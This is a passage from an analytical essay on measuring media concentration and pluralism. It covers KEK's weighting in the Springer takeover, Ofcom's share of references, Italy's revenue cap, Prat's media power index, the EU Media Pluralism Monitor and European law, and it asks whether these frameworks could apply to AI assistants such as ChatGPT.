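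In Germany, a private company may own as many national television channels as it likes unless it gains "dominant opinion power", which the law presumes once its channels reach 30% of viewing over a year. A second test, set out in law professor Christine Langenfeld's lecture notes of 2006–07, covers companies that are strong in several media. It applies from a 25% audience share if the company either dominates a related market, such as the press, or has as much influence overall as a broadcaster with 30%.

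In August 2005 Axel Springer, the publisher of the tabloid *Bild*, agreed to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1. *Bild* had about 12 million readers, according to DW's *German Media Board Rejects Springer's Takeover Plans* (2006). The commission that applies the audience limit, known as KEK, had to decide how much television a tabloid is worth. It multiplied the company's share of each medium by a weight that expressed the medium's influence relative to television, then added up the results:

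Television equivalent = television share + sum of (weight × share of each other medium) − deduction

The deduction of five percentage points rewards broadcasters for giving airtime to regional programmes and independent producers. KEK's figures for the merged company were these:

| Medium | Company's share | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 22.06% | 1 | 22 |
| Daily newspapers | 26% | 2/3 | 17 |
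| TV listings magazines | 29% | 1/7 | 4 |
| Other magazines | 8.16% | 1/10 | 1 |
| Online | 5.7% | 1/2 | 3 |
| Radio | 1% | 1/2 | 0 |
| Deduction | | | −5 |
| **Total** | | | **42** |

On 10 January 2006 KEK refused to approve the takeover. The Bavarian media authority disagreed and then commissioned TNS Infratest, a market research company, to review the arithmetic. *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht* (2006) appeared two weeks later and called the method arbitrary. KEK had justified its weights by how topical each medium was, how widely it reached and how strongly it affected people. Those criteria are sensible, but they don't determine whether a newspaper's weight should be two-thirds or one-half.

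TNS Infratest also found that KEK could raise the total by dividing a market into smaller ones. Springer sold 11.8% of all magazines. With a single weight between KEK's two, that share would have added 1.2 to 1.7 points. KEK instead treated TV listings magazines, where Springer was strong, as a separate market and arrived at 5 points. The same method put Springer's rival Bertelsmann, the owner of the RTL channels, at 37%, although KEK had not considered Bertelsmann's holdings in other media especially significant. Part of that 37% came from a weight TNS Infratest had supplied itself, but Bertelsmann would have passed 30% without it.

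The company also objected that the television equivalents of all German media groups would add up to far more than 100%. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the law required KEK to compare a mixed media company with a broadcaster, and the results of such a conversion need not add up to 100%.

The choice of weights mattered more. TNS Infratest suggested weighting each medium by the time people spend with it, which was 220 minutes a day for television, 221 for radio, 44 for the internet, 28 for newspapers and 12 for magazines. With those weights, and a single market for magazines, the merged company's share is about 28% before the deduction and 23% after it, below the threshold. But time is also a doubtful measure, because it gives films and football the same weight as the news, and half an hour with *Bild* may contain more politics than an evening of television.

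Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also objected to the takeover. Springer had refused KEK's request to give up a television station, but the day after KEK's decision it offered to sell the ProSieben channel to satisfy the Bundeskartellamt (Bundeskartellamt, *Axel Springer prepared to forgo acquisition of ProSieben*, 2006). The Bundeskartellamt banned the merger anyway, and Springer gave up. Germany's Federal Supreme Court upheld the ban in June 2010 (Yliniva-Hoffmann, *BGH Confirms Ban on Merger between Springer and ProSiebenSat1*, 2010).

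On 15 February 2012 the Bavarian Administrative Court ruled against KEK and in Springer's favour, as Yliniva-Hoffmann reported. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result in January 2014, eight years after the deal had collapsed. KEK's decision was legally weak because of the 25% condition. ProSiebenSat.1 had only 22% of viewing, or 17% after the deduction, so KEK had counted the newspapers to put the company over a limit when it was not close enough to that limit under the ordinary test.

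### Ofcom's share of references

British law has no audience limit for media mergers of this kind. A minister can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether a merger would leave enough separate people in control of the media that serve an audience. Under its 2015 framework, Ofcom looks at the availability, consumption and impact of news sources. In *Proposed acquisition of Sky by Twenty-First Century Fox*, the media scholar Steven Barnett (2017) discussed these three indicators and urged Ofcom to apply them to the sale of Sky.

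Ofcom's best-known measure of consumption is the share of references. Its researchers ask a sample of adults which news sources they use and how often. Each source a person names is one reference, and sources used more often count for more:

Share of references = a company's references, weighted by frequency of use ÷ all references, weighted the same way

Suppose the survey has only three respondents. Ann uses the BBC and the *Sun* every day. Ben watches Sky News every day and the BBC once a week. Cara uses the BBC and ITV every day. If each use in a week counts as one reference, the BBC has 15 references and Sky News, the *Sun* and ITV have 7 each, for a total of 36. Sky News has 19% of the total. If the owner of the *Sun* buys Sky News, their combined share is 39%.

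This method counts every use of every medium in the same unit, so it avoids KEK's problem of converting newspaper use into a television equivalent. But it gives a two-minute radio bulletin the same weight as an hour with a newspaper. The survey also depends on people's memories, and someone who reads an article through Facebook may not remember who published it.

The measure's most important test was 21st Century Fox's bid for the 61% of Sky it didn't own. Rupert Murdoch's family trust had large stakes in both Fox and News Corp, the publisher of the *Sun* and the *Times*, so the reviewers counted all their news together. The European Commission had approved the deal in April 2017 because Fox and Sky operated in different markets, according to IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. That decision dealt with competition and didn't settle whether the deal would concentrate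 power over opinion.

Ofcom's *Public interest test for the proposed acquisition of Sky plc* (2017) raised concerns about plurality, and the government referred the case to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Ofcom had put the combined share of references at about 10%, which the CMA revised to between 10% and 14%. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by 21st Century Fox, Inc of Sky Plc* (2018) provisionally found that the deal would be against the public interest because of its effect on media plurality.

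A share of 10% to 14% would cause a regulator little concern on its own, and the BBC's share was several times larger. The CMA also considered that the Murdoch outlets reached nearly a third of the population, that they worked across television, radio, newspapers and the internet, and that the family already had unusual access to politicians. It used the share to compare the companies, but its decision rested on judgement. Ofcom's *Report on public interest test*, from its earlier review of News Corp's 2010 bid for Sky, describes the assessment as "inevitably a matter of judgment".

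In June 2018 the government agreed to let Fox buy Sky if it sold Sky News to Disney. Three months later the American cable company Comcast outbid Fox for the whole of Sky, so the remedy was never tested.

### Italy's revenue cap

Italy measured money. A law from 2004, later incorporated into its broadcasting code, defined an "integrated communications system" that included broadcasting, the press, cinema, advertising and online publishing. No company could take more than 20% of the revenue of that whole system. A stricter limit applied to large telecoms companies:

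If a company's share of telecoms revenue is above 40%, its share of integrated communications revenue may not be above 10%.

The French media group Vivendi was the largest shareholder in the telephone company Telecom Italia. In late 2016 it also bought 28.8% of Mediaset, the broadcaster controlled by Silvio Berlusconi's family. The Italian regulator, AGCOM, calculated that Telecom Italia had about 46% of telecoms revenue and Mediaset about 13% of the integrated system. It attributed both figures to Vivendi, which put the group over both limits. In April 2017 AGCOM gave Vivendi a year to reduce one of the holdings. Vivendi moved two-thirds of its Mediaset shares to an independent trustee and went to court.

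The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Vivendi* (C-719/18). In September 2020 the court accepted that a country may restrict investment to protect media pluralism, but held that this rule was not a suitable way to do it because its revenue thresholds bore no relation to the risk to pluralism. Revenue doesn't show whether a company can influence what the media publish. A telephone company may carry a newspaper's website without choosing any of its content, and EU law treats carrying content and producing it as separate activities.

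It also criticised Italy's definition of the telecoms sector, which left out retail mobile services and satellite, among other services, although people increasingly used them to get their news. And AGCOM had counted all of Mediaset's revenue towards Vivendi's, even though Berlusconi's holding company still controlled the broadcaster.

That December, an Italian court annulled AGCOM's order. In 2021 Italy replaced the fixed caps with a case-by-case assessment in which revenue shares are warning signs.

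### Prat's attention share and media power index

All four measures combine shares of outlets, audiences or revenue. The economist Andrea Prat thinks regulators should start with which news sources each voter relies on. In his paper *Media Power* (2018), each voter has one unit of attention, which in the simplest version they divide equally among the sources they follow. A source's attention share is the average amount it receives across all voters.

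Two newspapers can reach the same number of voters but have different attention shares. If 40 out of 100 voters read the *Mail* and follow no other news, each gives it all their attention, and its attention share is 40%. If another 40 read the *Post* and divide their attention equally between it and three other sources, each gives it a quarter of their attention, and its attention share is 10%. Both papers would score the same 40% on a measure of reach, even though the *Mail* is its readers' only source of news.

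Prat then asks how bad a candidate an owner could get elected under worst-case assumptions. The owner reports only news that favours the worse candidate, all other outlets report honestly, and voters don't notice the bias. In the extreme case, each voter remembers a single news item, drawn at random from the sources they follow, and votes accordingly.

Suppose that 70% of honest news items favour the better candidate. If the owner of the *Mail*, which has 40% of attention, backs the worse candidate, the better one gets votes only from the other 60%. That is 0.6 × 70%, or 42% of the vote, so the better candidate loses. If the owner of the *Post*, which has 10% of attention, does the same, the better candidate gets 0.9 × 70%, or 63%, and wins.

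To beat the *Mail*, the better candidate would need more than 83% of honest news items, because 0.6 × 83.3% is 50%. That means a lead of about 67 points over the opponent in the honest news. Prat's media power index is this lead written as a fraction. For an owner with an attention share a of less than one half, it is:

Media power = a / (1 − a)

The *Mail* has a media power of 0.67 and the *Post* 0.11. The index reaches its maximum of 1 at an attention share of one half, and above that the owner could defeat a candidate whom every honest news item favoured. Because the denominator shrinks as the attention share grows, a merged company has more media power than the two companies' separate scores added together. Two companies with attention shares of 20% have a media power of 0.25 each, but 0.67 if they merge. The formula also gives 0.67 if they stay separate but push the same candidate.

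The index is a generous upper limit on influence, since many readers know their newspaper's politics and discount what it prints, and others choose it because they already agree with it. Prat defends assuming the worst case because regulators don't know how sceptical voters are, and an owner who is harmless even under these assumptions needs no further attention. A high score is less informative, because the company could be dangerous or its audience could be ignoring its advice.

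Prat calculated the index for the United States from 2000 to 2012 and found that the four most powerful media companies were all broadcasters. He has proposed attention shares as a way to screen media mergers. Attention shares require more detailed data than the other measures, because the regulator has to know which combination of sources each person uses, and totals for each newspaper or channel don't show that.

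### Which sources, what weights and where to draw the line

Regulators first have to choose which sources to include, and their choices are now outdated. In 2024 RTL had 21.5% of German television viewing and ProSiebenSat.1 had 14.2%, while public broadcasters, which are exempt from the 30% limit, had 52.3%. No private company was near the limit. KEK's chairman, Georgios Gounalakis (2025), reports in *Social Media, KI & Co* that Germans aged 14 to 29 spend almost three times as long watching videos on social media as watching traditional television. According to Schmitz-Berndt (2025), in *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion*, KEK itself now says that a law built around television no longer fits, and names AI as a force for further concentration.

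Other countries have the same gap. *Media Concentration Law* (Seipp, 2023) found that only six EU member states extended their audience share measures to online media, and those six included only broadcasters' on-demand services, not news websites or platforms.

It's also unclear which company a news item should count toward when one company produces it and another carries it. In 2017 Sky made the national bulletins for most British commercial radio stations, so Ofcom looked at both the brand that people named and the company that had produced the news. Anyone building an index for AI assistants would face the same choice when several apps run on one company's model.

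KEK's commissioners chose their weights by discussion, the FCC took some of its weights from a survey but lost much of the benefit by treating all stations alike, and Italy used revenue. Only Prat derived his weights from an explicit account of how news affects votes. Critics can argue with his assumptions, which is harder to do with a figure like two-thirds. For a merger review, though, his data probably matter more than his formula, because knowing who relies on a single source is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of his theory.

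With a fixed threshold, companies know in advance what they may own, and a government finds it harder to favour its friends. KEK lost because it went below the threshold in its own statute, and Italy lost because nobody could connect 10% of revenue with any danger to debate. Ofcom avoided both problems by having no threshold. But that leaves more room for politics, since a minister makes the final decision without a number that settles it. This is a serious drawback after the FCC's treatment of *The View*.

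Like the HHI, these measures do not account for what the media say. If Springer had sold ProSieben to a buyer with the same politics, KEK's figure would have fallen even though viewers heard the same opinions.

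## Do European pluralism indicators capture diversity of viewpoint?

The FCC and KEK each tried to express power over opinion as a figure based on market shares. The *Media Pluralism Monitor*, an annual study of 31 European countries, covers much more, from the number of owners in television to attacks on journalists. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom at the European University Institute in Florence produces the study. The EU partly funds it, and the European Commission cites the results in its yearly report on the rule of law.

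The Monitor has 20 indicators, five in each of four areas. Fundamental Protection covers freedom of expression, journalists' safety and independent regulators. Market Plurality covers who owns the media and whether outlets are financially viable. Political Independence covers whether politicians control the media, and Social Inclusiveness covers access for minorities, women, local communities and people with disabilities. The indicators are based on about 200 questions, called variables, which a team of local experts answers for each country. The answers are used to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100%, where lower is better.

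### From one answer to a country score

*Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (Blagojev, Bleyer-Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Centre turns the answers into a score. Each answer becomes a number between 0 (low risk) and 1 (high risk). A yes-or-no question can only score 0 or 1. A question about attacks on journalists scores 0 if there were no attacks or threats, 0.5 if there were only threats, and 1 if there were both. Where the answer is a figure, such as a market share, thresholds sort it into a low, medium or high risk band. Two countries in the same band get the same score, even if their markets are quite different.

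One of the questions asks what share of the audiovisual market the four largest owners have. Suppose the Czech team's figure is above the threshold for high risk, so the answer scores 1. The Centre combines it with a similar question about audience share to get a score for concentration in television. This is one of six parts of an indicator called "plurality of media providers". Three more parts measure concentration in radio, newspapers and digital media, and the last two cover ownership across several media and the legal limits on concentration. The Centre weights the four media sectors by how much people use them:

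Sector weight = 4 × the sector's share of media use

Indicator score = sum of (weight × score of each part) ÷ sum of the weights

The two remaining parts have a weight of 1 each, so the weights add up to 6. If television accounted for 40% of media use, its weight would be 1.6. Moving television concentration from no risk to the maximum would then raise the indicator by 1.6 ÷ 6, or about 27 points. The indicator is one of five in the Market Plurality area, so the area's score would rise by about 5 points. The area is one of four, so the country's score would rise by about 1.3 points.

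The 2026 scores for the Czech Republic and Slovakia come from the Centre's *The Czech Republic 2026* (2026) and *Slovakia 2026* (2026). The trade website CEETV reported the previous year's Czech scores in *High ownership concentration threatens media plurality in the Czech Republic, report finds* (2025).

| Area | Czech Republic 2025 | Czech Republic 2026 | Slovakia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Protection | 32% | 36% | 49% |
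| Market Plurality | 78% | 74% | 69% |
| Political Independence | 36% | 35% | 52% |
| Social Inclusiveness | 62% | 61% | 57% |
| **Overall** | **52%** | **51%** | **57%** |

The overall score is the simple average of the four area scores. For the Czech Republic in 2026, that is 51.5%, which the Centre published as 51%. The Centre sorts scores into six bands, and 51% is the lowest score in the "medium-high risk" band.

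### Very high risk on concentration

The average risk score for media pluralism in the EU was 49% in 2026, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa's *Nation stays 13th in EU media pluralism index* (2026). Sweden had the lowest risk, at 26%, followed by Germany at 30%. The worst problem was concentration. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom reports that the two indicators with the highest risk were plurality of media providers and plurality in digital markets. Both were in the "very high" band, which starts at 84%, as in the Centre's 2025 results.

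The Swedish magazine Aktuellt i Politiken reported in *Mediekoncentration ett problem i alla EU-länder* that every EU country was at "high risk" or worse for concentration of media ownership, including Sweden and Germany, which had the best overall scores. An indicator that every country fails is hard to interpret. Ownership may be too concentrated everywhere, but a small country may also be unable to support more than four serious television companies, whatever its laws.

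The indicator for digital markets covers the companies that stand between the media and the public, such as search engines and social networks. It measures the share of online advertising and of the total digital audience held by the four largest companies. The 2025 edition added a question on whether generative AI companies had agreements to pay the media for using their copyrighted material. The answer matters to publishers but reveals little about diversity of viewpoint. If an AI company paid every newspaper in Prague, the Czech Republic would get a better mark on this question, even if the company's assistant summarised all of them from the same political angle.

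The Monitor's rule on missing figures may be more useful for AI assistants. If a country has neither audience nor revenue figures for a media sector, the Centre records a very high risk, because a regulator needs such figures to limit concentration. If AI companies kept their usage figures secret, that would count as a risk under the same rule, rather than as missing data.

### Judgement, averages and borders

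Many of the Monitor's answers depend on the opinions of a few academics. In 2026 Spain moved from medium-low to medium-high risk in Fundamental Protection. *La protección a los periodistas españoles empeora* (Varela, 2026) reports that the Spanish team attributed the change to a government bill. The team read the bill as letting the competition regulator order the removal of online content, which only the courts could do. The concern is reasonable, but the bill was not yet law, and a team that trusted the regulator more might have read it differently.

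Staff at the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom check every country's answers for sources and consistency. A group of national experts reviews the most subjective answers, although the country team decides whether to change anything. For some countries, an outside scholar also reviews all the answers. The Centre publishes the questionnaire and the data, so anyone who disagrees about the Spanish bill can find the answer and dispute it. These checks make careless answers less likely, but reviewers won't correct assumptions they share with the country team. Still, it's difficult to see how a monitor could do without judgement, because no statistic shows whether the editor of a public broadcaster is afraid of a minister.

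Averaging is a more serious problem, because it lets different kinds of risk cancel out. Between 2025 and 2026 the Czech score for Fundamental Protection got four points worse and the score for Market Plurality got four points better, so the overall score hardly changed. Slovakia's overall score is six points worse than the Czech one, but its score for Political Independence is 17 points worse and its score for Market Plurality is better. The method also gives each of the 20 indicators the same weight in the total, so a better score for media literacy could offset a worse one for concentration of ownership.

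The Centre publishes the separate scores, so readers can look at those. In 2025, Blagojev and colleagues also gave more space to description and less to comparing scores. The 2025 edition changed or added 40 of the 200 variables, so the Centre warns in *MPM 2025 results* (2025) that its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. But the press still reports the ranking. Lusa's headline, for example, was that Portugal had stayed in 13th place.

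Another criticism, made in The Conversation's *The EU measures media freedom country by country* (2026), is that global platforms and AI assistants create Europe-wide risks, which Europe still assesses mainly one country at a time. The article accepts that national assessments are still necessary because media law, ownership and political pressure differ so much between countries, but calls for Europe to treat cross-border risks as European ones too.

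Television shows what assessing media ownership country by country can miss. The Italian group Media for Europe, formerly Berlusconi's Mediaset, recently took over ProSiebenSat.1, which Springer had failed to buy in 2006. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, KEK found the takeover harmless, mainly because it didn't change ProSiebenSat.1's position in Germany. The group has also bought into Impresa, one of Portugal's four major media operators, according to Lusa. Each national report can be correct about its own market, but none covers the group's combined holdings in all three countries. AI assistants cross borders more easily than broadcasters, because their makers don't have to buy anything in Lisbon or Prague for the assistants to answer political questions there.

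The Monitor doesn't directly measure which views people encounter, and this is the criticism most relevant to assistants. It comes closest with public broadcasters. The 2025 edition has three questions on whether they represent political actors and viewpoints fairly outside election periods, and others on election coverage by public and private channels. These questions are about internal pluralism and depend on experts' assessments of the broadcasters' output. In Napoli's terms, the Monitor measures source diversity in detail, content diversity in places and exposure diversity hardly at all. Its concentration scores, like the HHI, don't reflect what the owners' channels broadcast. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) lists the sources cited by ten AI systems in Hungary, but a list of sources alone wouldn't show which views users encounter, since an answer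 can lean differently from its sources.

Defenders of ownership indicators can argue that diversity of ownership is a good proxy for diversity of viewpoint. Counting owners takes much less work than analysing a year of news, and regulators can do it without judging anyone's politics. But the proxy works only if different owners tend to produce different content and outlets become more alike when one company buys them. Researchers have tested both assumptions in the United States.

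### Do newspapers follow their owners or their readers?

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the language of newspapers with that of politicians in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They searched the 2005 record of debates in Congress for phrases that one party used far more than the other, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. They then counted how often 1,000 such phrases appeared in 433 daily newspapers. They gave each newspaper a score, which they called its slant, based on whether its language was closer to that of Republicans in Congress (right-leaning) or Democrats (left-leaning).

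Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers in conservative areas used more Republican language, and that right-leaning papers sold better in the more Republican postcodes within their territory. They also estimated which slant would earn each newspaper the most money, and found that the average paper's actual slant was close to it. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant.

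The identity of the owner explained far less. Chains tend to buy newspapers in the same part of the country, where readers have similar politics. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro took location into account, most of the resemblance between newspapers with the same owner disappeared.

If readers' politics alone determined a newspaper's slant, ownership limits would do little for diversity of viewpoint. Splitting up a chain of newspapers in rural Texas would produce several owners whose papers all served the same conservative readers. However, most of the variation in slant remained unexplained, and some of it was probably noise in the measure. The study also compares newspapers at one moment, so it doesn't show whether a paper's slant changes under a new owner.

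### Placing newspapers on the same scale as judges

In *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009), Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn studied newspapers before and after mergers. They used editorials, because newspapers openly take sides in them, and chose those about US Supreme Court decisions, because many newspapers comment on these and the sides are clear. When a newspaper praised or attacked a ruling, they recorded this as a vote with the majority or with the dissenting justices. They collected more than 1,600 positions that 25 leading newspapers took between 1988 and 2004.

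Counting how often two newspapers agree wouldn't work well, because they write about different cases. One may comment on abortion and gun control, and the other on taxes and patents. But the justices vote on nearly all the cases, so they provide a common yardstick. Ho and Quinn used a statistical model that places newspapers and justices on a single line from left to right. In simplified form:

Chance of taking the conservative side in a case = F(a + b × position)

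"Position" is where the newspaper or justice stands on the line, with higher numbers further to the right. F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each case has its own a, which measures how readily everyone takes the conservative side, and its own b, which measures how sharply the case divides left from right. Fitting the model gives the positions and case values that best match all the votes and editorials together.

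If a case has an a of 0 and a b of 1, the curve that such models commonly use gives a newspaper at +1 an 84% probability of taking the conservative side, and a newspaper at −1 a 16% probability, so an editorial on the case is good evidence of where a newspaper stands. If b were 0, the probability would be 50% for every newspaper, and an editorial would be no evidence of the paper's politics. The model therefore gives more weight to disputes that separate left from right, without anyone having to decide beforehand which ones those are.

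Ho and Quinn then followed newspapers through five mergers and acquisitions. Some papers kept their positions under the new owner, some moved closer together and others moved further apart. Five mergers are too few to show which outcome is normal, and 1,600 editorials come to fewer than four per newspaper per year, so small shifts are hard to detect. A newspaper's view of the Supreme Court may also be a poor guide to its view of a local strike. Still, the results show that common ownership does not always make newspapers' opinions converge.

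### What Sinclair did to local television

Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found a much clearer effect in *Local News and National Politics* (2019). They studied Sinclair, a politically conservative owner of local television stations across the United States. In September 2017, Sinclair bought a group of stations from a smaller company, Bonten Media. Martin and McCrain used transcripts of about 7.4 million segments from 743 stations that year to compare the stations Sinclair bought with their competitors in the same cities, before and after the sale. The competitors served the same viewers and had the same events to cover. Hazlett and Sosa had no such comparison group when they studied the end of the fairness doctrine.

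After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of airtime they gave to national politics rose by about three percentage points relative to their competitors, an increase equal to roughly a quarter of the average station's share. Most of that time came from coverage of local politics. The stations' language also moved to the right, on a measure similar to Gentzkow and Shapiro's. Their audience shrank slightly, so Sinclair was not simply giving viewers what they wanted.

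The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because the average effect of owners can be close to zero even if a few of them change their outlets a great deal. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied the average effect across hundreds of newspapers, many of which belonged to chains that made money by suiting local readers. Martin and McCrain studied Sinclair, an owner with strong political views that produced commentary centrally and required its stations to broadcast it. This commentary included segments by Boris Epshteyn, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A centrally made segment costs less per station than local reporting, which may have made up for some lost viewers.

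The kind of content may matter too. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the wording of whole newspapers, most of which is routine news written by local reporters. Ho and Quinn measured editorials, which a new owner could change by replacing one editor, and still found that some papers' viewpoints didn't change. Owners often seem to have the power to change an outlet's viewpoint but not use it. This is compatible with Baker's argument for dispersing ownership, because he worried that owners could use that power, as Sinclair did.

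A count of owners can't distinguish Sinclair from a chain that lets its newsrooms make their own editorial decisions. The Monitor has a separate indicator for owners' influence on editorial content, and a well-informed expert would probably have rated the two chains differently on it. But that indicator would not show whether stations with different owners had moved towards the same opinions. Ho and Quinn's scale could show this, provided the stations publicly took positions on the same disputes.

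## What does European law require, and does it reach AI assistants?

European states have a legal duty to protect media pluralism, whatever their score on the Monitor. This duty comes from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. Article 10 doesn't mention pluralism, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg developed the duty from it in disputes over who could broadcast and on what terms.

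### The state as guarantor of pluralism

Until the early 1990s, Austrian law let only the public broadcaster run radio and television stations. A residents' association in Linz wanted to make a cable channel for its housing estate, and the politician Jörg Haider wanted to start a private radio station in Carinthia. The monopoly blocked both plans and those of three other applicants to the Court. In *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993), the Court ruled for all five. It called the state the "ultimate guarantor" of pluralism, but held that a public monopoly was the most restrictive way to provide it. Austria had argued that its market was too small for several stations and that private monopolies would take over. The judges replied that countries of similar size had both public and private stations, along with rules to prevent private monopolies.

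The Court also held that a shortage of frequencies could no longer justify the monopoly. The state's duty remained, because the judges based it on what the public needs to know in a democracy. In Red Lion, by contrast, the US Supreme Court had based broadcasters' duties on the scarcity of frequencies. AI assistants don't use broadcast frequencies, which makes the American argument difficult to extend to them but doesn't limit the European one.

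In 1999 Centro Europa 7 won a licence for a national television channel in Italy, but the government gave it no frequencies for almost ten years. Temporary laws let existing channels, including one of Berlusconi's, keep frequencies they would otherwise have had to give up. In *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 10 and awarded the company €10 million. It held that true pluralism requires newcomers to be able to get on air in practice, even if a country already has several channels and anyone may start one in theory. Brogi and Albanesi explain that a state must put in place laws and institutions that make pluralism effective, as well as leave speakers alone.

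The duty to protect media pluralism falls on governments, so nobody can sue OpenAI in the European Court of Human Rights over ChatGPT's answers. Someone could in principle sue a state for letting one assistant dominate public debate, but the case would be difficult to win. The applicant would probably have nothing comparable to Centro Europa 7's licence and decade of official obstruction. The Court has also let states choose how they protect pluralism.

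### When a state may demand balance from a private channel

One method is to impose internal pluralism on private companies, as the fairness doctrine did. The Court considered this in *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022). NIT was a private television channel with national coverage that supported the Communist Party, which had gone into opposition in 2009. Moldovan law required balance in the news. The regulator repeatedly penalised NIT for bulletins that favoured the party, and revoked its licence in April 2012. The Court found no violation of Article 10, although three of the seventeen judges dissented.

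The majority accepted that a state may restrict a broadcaster to secure the audience's right to balanced news coverage of public affairs. It also held that courts should look at internal and external pluralism together. If a country has many channels with different politics, a one-sided channel does less harm, and the case for strict balance is weaker. But Moldova could still demand balance from NIT even though other channels existed.

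Closing an opposition channel is an extreme measure, and the judges looked closely at how Moldova had done it. The regulator had started with milder penalties and gradually increased them. NIT could still put its programmes on the internet and could apply for a new licence after a year. It had also had a fair chance to contest the decision. The Court also examined whether the regulator was independent of the government and found that it was. After the FCC's campaign against *The View*, readers may most want courts to test that condition.

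NIT gives European governments some room to require balance from a private company, but less than it first appears when the company makes an AI assistant. Moldova took away NIT's frequency, but NIT could still publish online. If a regulator took an assistant offline, its maker would have no other way to reach users, so the ruling supports a warning or a fine much better than a ban. The ruling also concerned news, while people also ask assistants moral questions, such as whether euthanasia is wrong. The Court has not held that a state may require balance in answers to moral questions.

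The Court came closer to the subject in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), which Google won. It remarked that internet intermediaries which curate content, including by algorithm, have "duties of care and due diligence". According to the passage that Brogi and Albanesi quote, these duties may grow with the reach of the content. But the remark was about companies that arrange other people's material, and an assistant mostly writes its own.

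### The media plurality test

The EU turned part of this duty into detailed rules with the European Media Freedom Act of 2024. Article 22 requires every member state to have a media plurality test, a review of how a media merger would affect pluralism and editorial independence that is separate from the competition review. Reviewers must consider the merger's effects on public opinion and on the variety of media available, including online. They must also consider the newsrooms' protections from interference and whether the companies could survive without the merger. The test sets no fixed limit like the revenue cap that the EU's Court of Justice rejected in Vivendi.

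If a merger could affect the EU's internal market, the national authority must consult the European Board for Media Services, a body of national media regulators. Article 23 lets the Board give an opinion on a merger that no national authority has assessed, either on its own initiative or at the Commission's request, but the Board's opinions aren't binding.

Article 22 has applied since 8 August 2025, and most governments were not ready. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, only four countries had a separate assessment of media mergers in 2025, and even those assessments didn't always meet the new criteria. Sixteen countries reviewed such mergers on economic grounds alone. The rest had special procedures only for broadcasting. Countries that have since passed a law have mostly copied the wording of Article 22 without explaining how to apply it, and the Commission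 has not issued the guidelines it was supposed to.

The Board gave its first opinion on 9 April 2026, about the sale of the Swiss publisher Ringier's Hungarian business to Indamedia, a group that observers considered affiliated with Viktor Orbán's government. It concluded that the sale threatened both pluralism and editorial independence. The Board said it had intervened partly because Hungary had not assessed how the sale would affect pluralism. It also cited the merged company's audience and market position, the wider pattern of media ownership in Hungary and the obstacles facing competitors there.

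The Board was more cautious about Belgium, where the publisher Rossel was buying its rival IPM. After the deal, Rossel would own, alone or jointly, every French-language printed daily newspaper in the country. Belgium had no proper plurality test either, and its French-speaking media regulator referred the case to the Board, which expressed concern about a near-monopoly but declined to give a formal opinion because the case was "essentially national in nature". The competition authority approved the deal with light conditions.

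These two decisions are hard to reconcile. A near-monopoly over the printed press in one language seems at least as serious as the sale in Hungary, and in both countries the audience was mainly domestic. The Hungarian buyer's political ties probably explain the difference. That reason is defensible, but companies can't easily predict how the Board will apply it.

### Why an assistant is probably not a media service

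An assistant would easily meet the condition on which the Belgian referral failed, because the same model answers questions in Brussels and Budapest. The difficulty is that it must first fit the Act's definitions. A "media service" is a service whose principal purpose, or that of a separable part of it, is "providing programmes or press publications, under the editorial responsibility of a media service provider". Editorial responsibility means "effective control both over the selection of the programmes or press publications" and over their organisation.

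OpenAI has considerable control over what ChatGPT tells people, and it writes down how it wants to use that control. But it has no catalogue of programmes, a reply to one user isn't an article in a periodical, and nobody at the company selects or approves the reply before the user reads it. An assistant's maker therefore doesn't meet the definition of editorial responsibility, though it has much of the power the definition is meant to cover. If staff chose the items in a daily news briefing and an assistant read them aloud, the briefing might qualify, since a separable part of a service is enough.

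The plurality test is also limited to mergers and takeovers in which at least one of the companies is a media service provider or an online platform that gives access to media content. If OpenAI bought a newspaper, the test would apply because of the newspaper. If it bought a rival AI company, the test probably wouldn't apply. It certainly wouldn't apply if ChatGPT won over all its competitors' customers, because no company would have changed hands.

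### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, applies regardless of mergers. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine", the first AI assistant to be designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), up from about 120 million half a year earlier.

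The law defines an online search engine as an intermediary service on which people can search "in principle, all websites", on any subject, and which "returns results in any format" (full text in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The results need not be a list of links, which helps the Commission's case. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets the definition because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. An assistant with no web access, such as the original ChatGPT, would not meet it.

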